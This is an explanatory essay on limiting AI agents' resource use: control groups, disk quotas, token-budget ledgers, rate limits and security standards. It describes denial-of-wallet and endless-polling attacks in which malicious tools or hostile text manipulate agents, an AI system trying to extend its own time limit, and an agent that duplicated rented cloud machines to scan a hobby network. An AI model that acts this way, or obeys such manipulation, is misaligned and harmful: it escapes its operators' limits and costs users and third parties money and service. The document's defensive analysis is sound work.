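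Delaying calls helps when many well-behaved agents share a machine. It does little against a runaway command, because an estimate based on the last three calls cannot predict a fork bomb, and the proxy cannot control background processes from earlier calls. TideSand therefore still gives every container fixed processor and memory limits.

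## Exhaustion that these limits do not measure

Suppose an agent runs experiments in the earlier example group, which allows 200 tasks, 4 GiB of memory and two processors. Before each experiment, one small `cp` process copies a 1 GiB dataset into a new directory, and the agent never deletes the copies. At twenty experiments an hour, the agent can fill 500 GiB of free disk space in 25 hours without reaching any of the group's limits. Adding `io.max` would slow the copying, but the disk would still fill up.

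An agent can also run up a bill or overload somebody else's server without reaching these limits, because neither takes much memory or processor time on the agent's own machine.

### Disk quotas

A *disk quota* limits how much a file system stores for one owner. Linux file systems such as ext4 and XFS can count both the space a user's files occupy and the number of files. Each count has a soft and a hard limit. A user may exceed the soft limit for a grace period, normally seven days, so only the hard limit matters for most agent jobs.

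`setquota -u agent 18G 20G 900000 1000000 /home`

This command gives the account `agent` hard limits of 20 GiB and one million files on the file system at `/home`. It works only if an administrator has turned quotas on there.

The number of files matters because an ext4 file system gets a fixed number of inodes when it is formatted, by default one for every 16 KiB. A 100 GiB file system therefore has room for about 6.5 million files. If a JavaScript project and its dependencies contain 50,000 small files, an agent that makes a fresh copy for every job uses up the inodes after about 130 copies. Programs then report "No space left on device" although `df` still shows free space. The command `df -i` shows that the inodes have run out.

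A user quota counts all the files a user owns, whichever process wrote them. This includes files written by a cron job that an agent schedules under its own account, which a control group would miss. But if the agent shares the developer's account, the developer's files count too. The quota misses data that a database server stores for the agent, because the server's account owns those files.

*Project quotas* suit a shared account better. The administrator gives a directory a project number, new files inside inherit it, and the limit applies to everything with that number. These quotas stop accidents more reliably than attacks, because a file's owner can normally change its project number, though not from a process in its own user namespace.

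On a Mac, an administrator can give the agent a separate APFS volume with a maximum size. Windows can limit how much each user stores on an NTFS volume.

### Temporary files that occupy memory

Anyone who mounts a tmpfs, the in-memory file system often used for `/tmp`, can limit its size:

`mount -t tmpfs -o size=1G,nr_inodes=100000 tmpfs /srv/agent-tmp`

A tmpfs mounted without the `size` option is limited to half of the machine's physical memory. This limit applies to each tmpfs separately, so the limits of three such mounts add up to more memory than the machine has.

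Files in a tmpfs stay charged to memory after the command that wrote them exits, like the downloaded dataset in the earlier example. In the laptop layout, the commands' scopes share a slice limited to 12 GiB of memory and 2 GiB of swap. Suppose four test runs each leave 3 GiB of files in a tmpfs at `/tmp`. Their scopes disappear when they finish, but the 12 GiB still count towards the slice's limits. The kernel can move 2 GiB to swap, which leaves about 2 GiB of memory for a fifth command. If that command needs more, the OOM killer ends it, but the files remain.

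The default limit on `/tmp` is half of memory, which wouldn't help on that laptop because it is more than 15 GiB. With a limit of 4 GiB, the second test run would have received "No space left on device", which at least suggests that the files are the problem.

### An accounting agent's $50,000 hour

A harness uses almost no processor time while it waits for a model's reply, however expensive the reply is. The provider normally charges by the token, and the kernel does not count tokens.

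Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report from Google's security consultancy, includes a case in which an accident quickly became expensive. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to online services) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a second-hand account, attributes the loop to a corrupted empty value and a formatting tool that failed.

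The figures work out to about four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each. A single process could have sent them all, so a task or memory limit would probably have made no difference.

### Denial of wallet

The deliberate version is called *denial of wallet*, an attack that cheaply triggers resource use the victim has to pay for. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies one such attack on an agent. The attacker controls a remote tool that the agent already uses. The tool returns plausible but padded results and encourages further calls.

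Padding is expensive because each call to the model must resend the earlier conversation, including all previous results. If the first request has P tokens and each result adds T, then N calls process N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2 input tokens. With P = 5,000 and T = 1,000, fifty calls process about 1.5 million tokens and a hundred calls about 5.5 million. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the cost, but it still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

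Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with models from six families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which were old by 2026. From a slightly larger set, they could calculate the cost of 69 attack sessions and nine ordinary ones. The attack sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025. They report that one session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. That ratio overstates the problem because the sessions began with a prompt of only 2 to 10 tokens. The dollar amounts are a better guide, and they become serious when an agent runs thousands of sessions.

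Agents often need old tool results, so deleting them as a defence can make tasks fail. On twelve tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded twice with each of two providers when the harness deleted those results. When the harness replaced them with short summaries of the facts, agents succeeded ten times with one provider and eleven with the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them.

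Zhang and colleagues also propose four checks before each model call: the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the total cost so far. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the checks stopped every attack at all three strictness settings. However, the medium setting allows only 15 tool calls and $0.10 per session, and a coding agent may make hundreds of calls in a turn. With a fixed cap of $0.10, 13 of 24 longer jobs succeeded. When the harness released more money after verifying progress, 22 succeeded.

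### Checking forever

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a company that sells subscriptions to an agent and pays for the model calls itself. A malicious customer contributes a tool that reports whether some background work, such as synchronising a directory, has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary job and asks it to confirm that the background work is complete before stopping.

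The tool's reports are accurate, but other updates keep arriving, so the work is never complete. In one test, creating a channel for a team normally took the agent five tool calls. Under attack, it made 200 in each of three repetitions, stopping only because it reached the test's limit. The channel was correct each time. Neither the tool nor the request caused this alone, and the agent stopped normally when no updates arrived.

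The largest increase in any test was 93.88 times the normal number of requests. Yu and colleagues chose the benchmark tasks and the attacks that worked well on them, so this result shows what is possible rather than what a typical attack would achieve.

A check on prompt growth would probably miss this attack, because the status reports are short. A cap on the number of calls limits the damage. Having the harness do the waiting would use even fewer tokens, because an ordinary program can check a status 200 times without using any, then call the model once when the status changes.

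Checking an agent's answers does not reveal attacks that make it reason for longer. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) used hard puzzles on a web page to make agents produce up to ten times as many reasoning tokens, while the agents' accuracy stayed nearly normal.

### A budget ledger

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token ledger that works somewhat like a control group. All model and tool calls go through a *gateway*, a program that the operator controls. The operator divides a job into steps in advance, and each step gets one token budget, based on what similar work needed in normal runs. Retrying a step or restarting the agent doesn't renew the budget.

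Before each model call, the gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use. Suppose a step has a budget of 30,000 tokens. Its first request contains 8,000 and allows a reply of up to 4,000, so the gateway reserves 12,000. The reply takes only 500, so the gateway records 8,500 as spent and returns the rest, which leaves 21,500. A tool then returns a padded result of 10,000 tokens. The next request would contain 18,500 tokens and could need 22,500 with its reply, so the gateway blocks it.

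Reserving in advance also prevents simultaneous calls from each passing the check and together exceeding the budget. Koutný described the same weakness in Linux's per-user process limit.

| | Control group | Token ledger |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Memory, tasks, processor time and disk traffic of a group of processes | Input and output tokens of all model calls in a job |
| Who keeps the count | The kernel | The operator's gateway |
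| Whether the allowance comes back | Memory and task slots do when processes exit | Only the unused part of a reservation does |
| What happens at the limit | The kernel refuses a request, slows the group or kills a process | The gateway refuses the call and suspends the step |
| How work escapes the count | A service outside the group does it | The agent reaches a model without the gateway |

A program can't allocate memory without the kernel, but it can call a model without the gateway if it finds an API key in a file, so the gateway has to hold the only keys. The gateway counts tokens, not money, so paid services other than models would need their own limits.

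A suspended step can continue on a reserve that the gateway's operator sets aside at the start and never refills. The operator also limits the number of attempts to continue across the whole job. In tests on customer-service jobs with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, agents under the three kinds of attack succeeded in 55% to 64% of jobs with the reserve and 21% to 31% without it.

Without an attack, the ledger hardly changed success or token use. In an attack where a tool returned 512 KiB of repetitive text, the agent with the ledger used 77% fewer tokens than one with the same plan but no ledger, though cutting off long tool results might have achieved much of that. When padding accumulated over several calls, the saving was 22.5%, and success fell from 57% to 43%. Against repeated false errors, the ledger saved only 5%.

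The method needs jobs with known steps and results that a program can check, such as a changed order in a database. For open-ended coding, an operator could still use the reservation method with one budget for the whole session.

### Late bills and stolen keys

A billing alert is a poor substitute for a ledger because it can arrive too late. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), Amazon's budget controls rely on cloud billing data that can lag behind spending by up to 24 hours. The accounting agent did its spending in less than one hour.

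A ledger doesn't help if somebody steals the key and uses it elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Those calls didn't have to pass through the victim's computers, so only the provider could enforce a limit on them. The key itself therefore needs a spending or rate limit.

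### Load on other people's services

A small program can cause a lot of work on other machines. If an agent's script sends a server 50 searches a second, and each takes 200 milliseconds of processor time there, the script keeps ten of the server's processors busy. The script might use a few percent of one processor on its own machine.

An agent with a cloud account can also rent machines that the limits on its own computer don't cover. InfoQ describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small rented servers. The agent set up five machines, each with 48 virtual processors, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. It then repeated the set-up several times, which duplicated the machines. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the charge to $1,894. Members of the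 network estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough, and banned the agent.

A *rate limit* restricts how often a program may do something. One common design allows a burst of, say, 20 requests and then two more each second, which would slow the search script to a twenty-fifth of its speed. The agent also needs a limit on total requests, because two a second still add up to 1.2 million in a week.

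It also matters where the limit is applied. A firewall can limit new connections, but one connection may carry thousands of requests. A proxy can count the requests if it can decrypt the traffic. A separate limit for each destination does little against a scan, which may send only a few packets to each of many machines. To limit a scan, the operator needs a list of permitted addresses or a cap on how many addresses the agent may contact.

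The receiving service can set its own limit, as the mail provider in *Agents of Chaos* could have done for large attachments. Web services usually refuse excess requests with the error "Too Many Requests" and often specify how long to wait. A harness should enforce that wait itself, because a model given only the error may retry immediately.

InfoQ reports that Tobias Schmidt, a consultant on Amazon's cloud, recommends blocking large machine types in the agent's cloud account and sending an alert whenever somebody starts one. Amazon records the start within minutes, long before the cost appears on a bill.

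## Do these limits defend against denial of service?

Limits on memory, tasks and processor time can protect other users of a machine from an agent, but only if several conditions hold at once. The case for relying on them has six premises:

1. When somebody exhausts a shared resource, others lose service.
2. The limit covers every process that the agent starts or causes to start.
3. The kernel charges everything the agent uses to the agent's group.
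4. The limits of everyone on the machine add up to no more than the machine has.
5. The agent cannot change its limit.
6. Reaching the limit harms only the agent's own work.

If all six are true, an agent can't deny service to anyone else by using up a resource that has a limit. This doesn't apply to resources without a limit, such as tokens, or disk space without a quota.

### A laptop with one user

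The first premise looks irrelevant on a laptop where the developer is the only user. The catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, once exempted parts of a system that have only a single user or role. Tenable's *Resource Availability* contains this older text, but the current edition of the catalogue no longer includes the sentence with the exemption.

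The exception would be a poor fit for agents, because a developer who shares an account with an agent still loses the use of the editor when the agent's commands fill the memory. MITRE's *CWE-770*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the harm as falling on other "systems, applications, or processes", so the harm doesn't have to involve a second person.

People can also lose service before anything runs out. Two programs that read heavily from the same disk slow each other down long before either reaches a limit. But a fully used processor harms nobody if no other program needs it. An operator who only prevents exhaustion may still have a slow machine, so they also need weights or latency targets.

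### Work outside the agent's group

In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) raise a basic objection to the second premise: an agent isn't the same thing as a set of processes. Its job can span many tool calls and outside services, and its process may restart or move to another machine while the agent keeps its identity and goals. They propose a software layer above the operating system to keep track of each agent.

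This objection matters less for defending a single machine, because only processes on that machine can use its memory. It does matter for an agent's total memory use across machines, since an agent limited to 4 GiB on each of three machines can use 12 GiB.

The more practical gap on one machine is that services such as cron and Docker start processes for the agent outside its group. An operator can enforce the limits at a wider boundary or deny the agent access to the service. NIST's principle of *least privilege*, which gives each component only the privileges its function requires, supports denying access. Most coding jobs don't need to schedule anything, but some need to start containers, for example to test against a database. The container service then has to apply its own limit.

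Even when every process is in the right group, the third premise is only approximately true. A shared kernel does some work on behalf of all groups, and it can't always identify which group caused that work. The delayed disk writes described earlier are an example, and they can happen without a hostile program. A group's counters are therefore good evidence of what its processes use, but the processes may also cause work that the counters don't record.

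Resource use that the kernel doesn't charge to an agent's limits hardly matters for accidents. A runaway test suite mostly uses memory and processor time that the kernel charges, and a modest reserve covers the rest. A company that hosts strangers' agents has more reason to worry. It can give each customer a virtual machine, so that most of the otherwise uncharged work counts towards that customer's limits.

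NIST's principle of *minimized sharing* supports the same choice, because it lets components share a resource only when they have to. The virtual machines still share the software that runs them, and Anthropic notes that their security depends heavily on that software.

### Limits that fit the machine

Suppose a host has 128 GiB of memory, keeps 8 GiB for its own services, and runs thirty customers' agents with a limit of 8 GiB each. The limits add up to 240 GiB, but only fifteen agents can use their full allowance at once. Overcommitting memory like this can work well when the agents' usage peaks at different times.

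An attacker can make many agents reach their memory limits at the same time, for example by putting a memory-filling test in a widely used package. Sixteen agents running that test at once would exhaust the host, although none would have exceeded its limit.

The host can put all thirty agents in a parent group with a limit of 120 GiB. Its own services then keep their 8 GiB, but some agents can still leave too little memory for the others. To protect the customers from one another, the host has to lower each limit to 4 GiB or admit only fifteen customers. Both options cost money, so many hosts will probably accept the risk.

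Processor time is easier to share than memory. The kernel can take a processor away from a program within milliseconds, so equal weights give each of thirty customers at least two of sixty processors, however much the others try to use. It can take memory back only by reclaiming pages or killing a process. The limits on memory and task slots must therefore add up to no more than the machine has, but fair weights are enough for processor time.

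MITRE also suggests that a system close to its maximum could give further resources only to privileged users, or start taking them back from less privileged ones. It adds that this may save the system without stopping an attacker from harming other users. On the host above, the administrator could still log in, but half of the customers might be unable to work.

### Who can change the limit

Hostile text can lead an agent to do anything its account is allowed to do. The limit should therefore be controlled by an identity the agent does not have, such as the machine's administrator or the host of a virtual machine. MITRE also recommends that the system administrator define the limits.

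Developers can reasonably object that their agent is useful because it can install packages and change settings. However, an agent with those powers can often change its own limit too. The AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit even though no attacker was involved.

An operator can address most of that complaint by setting limits in two layers. The administrator sets a ceiling on everything the agent's account runs, and the harness or the agent chooses lower limits for individual commands. A misled agent can then raise its own limits only up to the ceiling.

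NIST's cautious rule is to assume that a combination of components is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. If the harness can change the limit, and a web page can influence the harness through the model, the limit is about as reliable as the model's resistance to hostile text. That resistance has improved, but it is not reliable enough to protect a shared server.

Sharma and Shah's design likewise treats the model's output as a proposal and leaves the decision to ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same request. A kernel limit already works this way. With a limit of 200 tasks, the fork that would create the 201st fails, whatever reason the model gives for starting another worker.

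Anthropic warns that sandboxed processes share the host's kernel, so a kernel vulnerability might let a program escape, and the limit may then no longer apply to it. This risk is remote for most developers, but a company that runs code from strangers has to plan for it, which is another reason to use virtual machines.

### Losing the user's work

The sixth premise is the weakest, because the agent is doing the user's work. A developer's agent might be three hours into converting a large dataset when the developer asks it to review a stranger's contribution, which includes a test that fills memory. If the test and the conversion run in the same control group, and the kernel kills the whole group at the limit, the conversion ends too. The stranger has then cost the developer three hours of work, though no one else on the machine is affected.

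A limit can even make this kind of attack easier. With a limit of 4 GiB on a 64 GiB machine, the hostile test needs to fill only a sixteenth as much memory to end the conversion. MITRE warns people who set limits about a related weakness, CWE-410, in which the supply of a resource is too small for peak demand, so an attacker can easily use it up.

Some responses to an exceeded limit add a risk. MITRE notes that if a system locks out suspected attackers, an attacker can impersonate a valid user to get that user locked out. A hosting company that suspends customers after three runaway jobs would have a similar problem, because a hostile README could cause all three.

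The harm can also spread outside the group. If the kernel kills Git while it is updating a repository, Git may leave a lock file behind. The developer's own Git commands in that repository then fail until somebody deletes the file, even though the developer's shell never came near a limit. MITRE warns generally that an uncontrolled failure can cause failures in programs that depend on the one that failed.

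Limits still reduce the size of an outage. On a server with fifty sessions, one runaway command can end all fifty if nothing limits it. With a limit on each session, it ends only its own session. If each command has its own limit and the harness runs outside those limits, only the runaway command ends, and the dataset conversion in the example survives. A conversion that saves its progress every ten minutes loses at most ten minutes of work even if the kernel kills it.

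These measures don't eliminate the outage. The user still loses some time, and if all fifty sessions run the same hostile test, so do all fifty users. The premise is therefore false as stated, but reaching the limit does mainly harm the person whose agent reached it. Everybody else benefits, though that person is not protected.

### What the security standards ask for

Several organisations publish security guidance that bears on these limits. NIST's SP 800-53 lists controls for US federal systems, and many other organisations also use it. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the mistakes that make software vulnerable. OWASP, a community organisation for software security, ranks the main risks of AI applications, and its entry on resource use is *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. OWASP (2025) released a second list, on agents, in December 2025. The CIS Docker Benchmark is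 a configuration checklist from the Center for Internet Security.

| Standard | What it asks for | What answers it on an agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SC-5, denial-of-service protection | Protect against the denial-of-service events that the organisation lists, or limit their effects | Whichever controls the organisation names for each event |
| NIST SC-6, resource availability | Allocate resources by priority, quota or another method | `cpu.weight` as a priority, `memory.max` and `pids.max` as quotas |
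| CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption | Control how a program allocates and maintains limited resources | Any limit in the earlier sections |
| CWE-770, allocation without limits or throttling | Restrict the size or number of resources that a program allocates for one user or client | A control group for each session |
| CWE-774, the same for file descriptors | Restrict the number of open descriptors | `RLIMIT_NOFILE` |
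| OWASP, unbounded consumption | Restrict how much a user can make a model do | Rate limits and token budgets, with timeouts for heavy operations |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Address ten risks, none of them named as resource exhaustion | Limits that contain the effects of unsafe commands |
| CIS Docker Benchmark | Limit each container's memory and processes, and set its processor priority | `--memory`, `--pids-limit` and `--cpu-shares` |

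NIST's two controls, SC-5 and SC-6, contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For a server that runs agents, the SC-5 entry might commit the organisation to using control groups and disk quotas to limit the effects of an agent's commands exhausting memory, tasks or disk space. The SC-6 entry might allocate memory and tasks by quota and processor time by priority. The notes to SC-5 list poor capacity planning as a cause of denial of service alongside attacks, so the control also covers exhaustion that an agent causes by accident. An optional addition to SC-5 recommends monitoring disk storage, memory and processor time.

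An organisation can still satisfy SC-5 without limiting any processes. NIST's examples mostly concern network traffic. Tarleton State University's *SC-5* policy begins with network defences, including spare internet connections and firewalls that block excessive inbound requests. None of these would stop a fork bomb that an agent starts inside the network.

SC-6 calls for priorities or quotas, but it is in none of NIST's *baselines*, the minimum sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, according to CSF Tools' *SC-6*. SC-5, which covers denial of service, is in all three, according to UpGuard's *SC-5*. An auditor working from the baselines will therefore ask about denial of service but need not ask about quotas.

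MITRE recommends that designers decide in advance how a program should behave at its limits, and that operators use the limits the operating system provides. It gives `setrlimit` as an example, but `setrlimit` alone would leave most of a process tree's total use unlimited. MITRE's examples of faulty code include a server that forks for every new connection without counting the connections. Codex did much the same when it started a new set of tool servers for each subagent. The Cursor scan that opened more than 100,000 files fits CWE-774.

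OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption is mostly about people who send a model too many requests or requests that are too expensive. Its remedies include user quotas, timeouts, a cap on queued actions, and keeping part of a service running under heavy load. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in its summary *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the risk rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition. The new entry emphasises attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing and the victim a lot, and it recommends spending caps and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent. The ranking is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because three quarters of it came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from recorded incidents.

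Giskard (2025) reproduces the ten titles in OWASP's list of risks for agents, which include tool misuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failures. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes unexpected code execution as agents running unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". Resource limits are part of that isolation, but an operator who reads only the titles could easily overlook them.

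The CIS benchmark is the most specific about containers. It also recommends sensible default limits on open files and a cap of five automatic restarts after a failure, which would stop a crashing agent from restarting indefinitely. But checking that a limit exists doesn't establish that it is effective, since a container allowed 75,000 tasks would pass.

### Reliability setting or security control

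Many administrators regard these limits as reliability settings, with good reason. The kernel sets no limits on a control group by default, and container software mostly keeps that default, which would be strange for a security feature. Nearly all the failures in the earlier sections were caused by bugs, and the people affected needed sensible limits more than a defence against an attacker.

Vulnerability databases treat missing resource limits as exploitable security flaws. GCVE's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling* lists 4,222 records under CWE-770. GCVE's *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* lists another 5,907 under the broader CWE-400, a category the database discourages using. These records cover all kinds of software, so they don't show how often anyone exploits a missing limit to attack an AI agent.

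Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a software developer, ranks denial-of-service flaws by *leverage*, the damage an attacker can do for a given effort. He fixes high-leverage flaws and is more willing to accept low-leverage ones. He argues that if an attacker must spend thousands of dollars to overload one server, the defender can probably add servers faster. An agent without resource limits gives an attacker high leverage, because one line in a test file takes little effort to write and could disable a machine that many people share.

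Prompt injection also makes it hard to plan for accidents and attacks separately, because a previously harmless agent can later run an attacker's command. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its 2026 list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls around it. Anthropic similarly includes a process limit in its hardened container to prevent fork bombs.

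Whether a limit is a security control or a reliability setting depends on who can change it. An 8 GiB limit on the whole slice of the agent's account is a security control because only an administrator can change it, but the same limit on a scope that the account itself controls is a reliability setting.

Reliability and security also call for different behaviour when a limit can't be applied. The Rust library described earlier runs a program without limits if the program can't join its control group. That default is defensible for reliability, since the user's job still runs, but it is a mistake for security. NIST's principle of *continuous protection* allows no gaps, even during startup or recovery from a failure, so a harness that can't apply the limit should refuse to run the command. An operator who relies on limits for security also has to check after every upgrade that they still apply,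 which someone who only wants a steady laptop may reasonably skip.

### Availability, but not secrets or correct data

Resource limits mostly protect availability, which security specialists usually distinguish from confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't have it) and integrity (keeping data correct). For example, if a test suite reaches its memory limit, the kernel kills it, and the company database on the same server keeps answering queries. Loss of availability is the only consequence MITRE lists for CWE-770.

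The same limit does not protect passwords. A hostile program can use one process and a few megabytes of memory to read a project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords and API keys, and send it to an attacker. An ordinary test uses more than that, so no practical limit would prevent the theft. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose such files. It recommends keeping them out of the agent's environment, restricting which network addresses the agent can reach, and having a proxy outside that environment add keys to requests so that the agent never handles the keys.

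Limits don't keep data correct either. Suppose an agent misunderstands a request and changes a tax rate in a shop's settings from 20% to 2%. The edit takes a moment and makes the file one byte smaller, so resource limits wouldn't stop it. File permissions or a read-only directory could. Anthropic also suggests an *overlay* file system, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer so someone can inspect them before applying them.

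A limit can damage data. If the kernel kills a command halfway through rewriting that settings file, the shop may be left with half a file. MITRE advises making sure that every failed request for resources leaves the system in a safe state. A program can do this for a file by writing a complete new copy and then renaming it over the old one, so that if the program is killed at any moment, either the old version or the new one remains.
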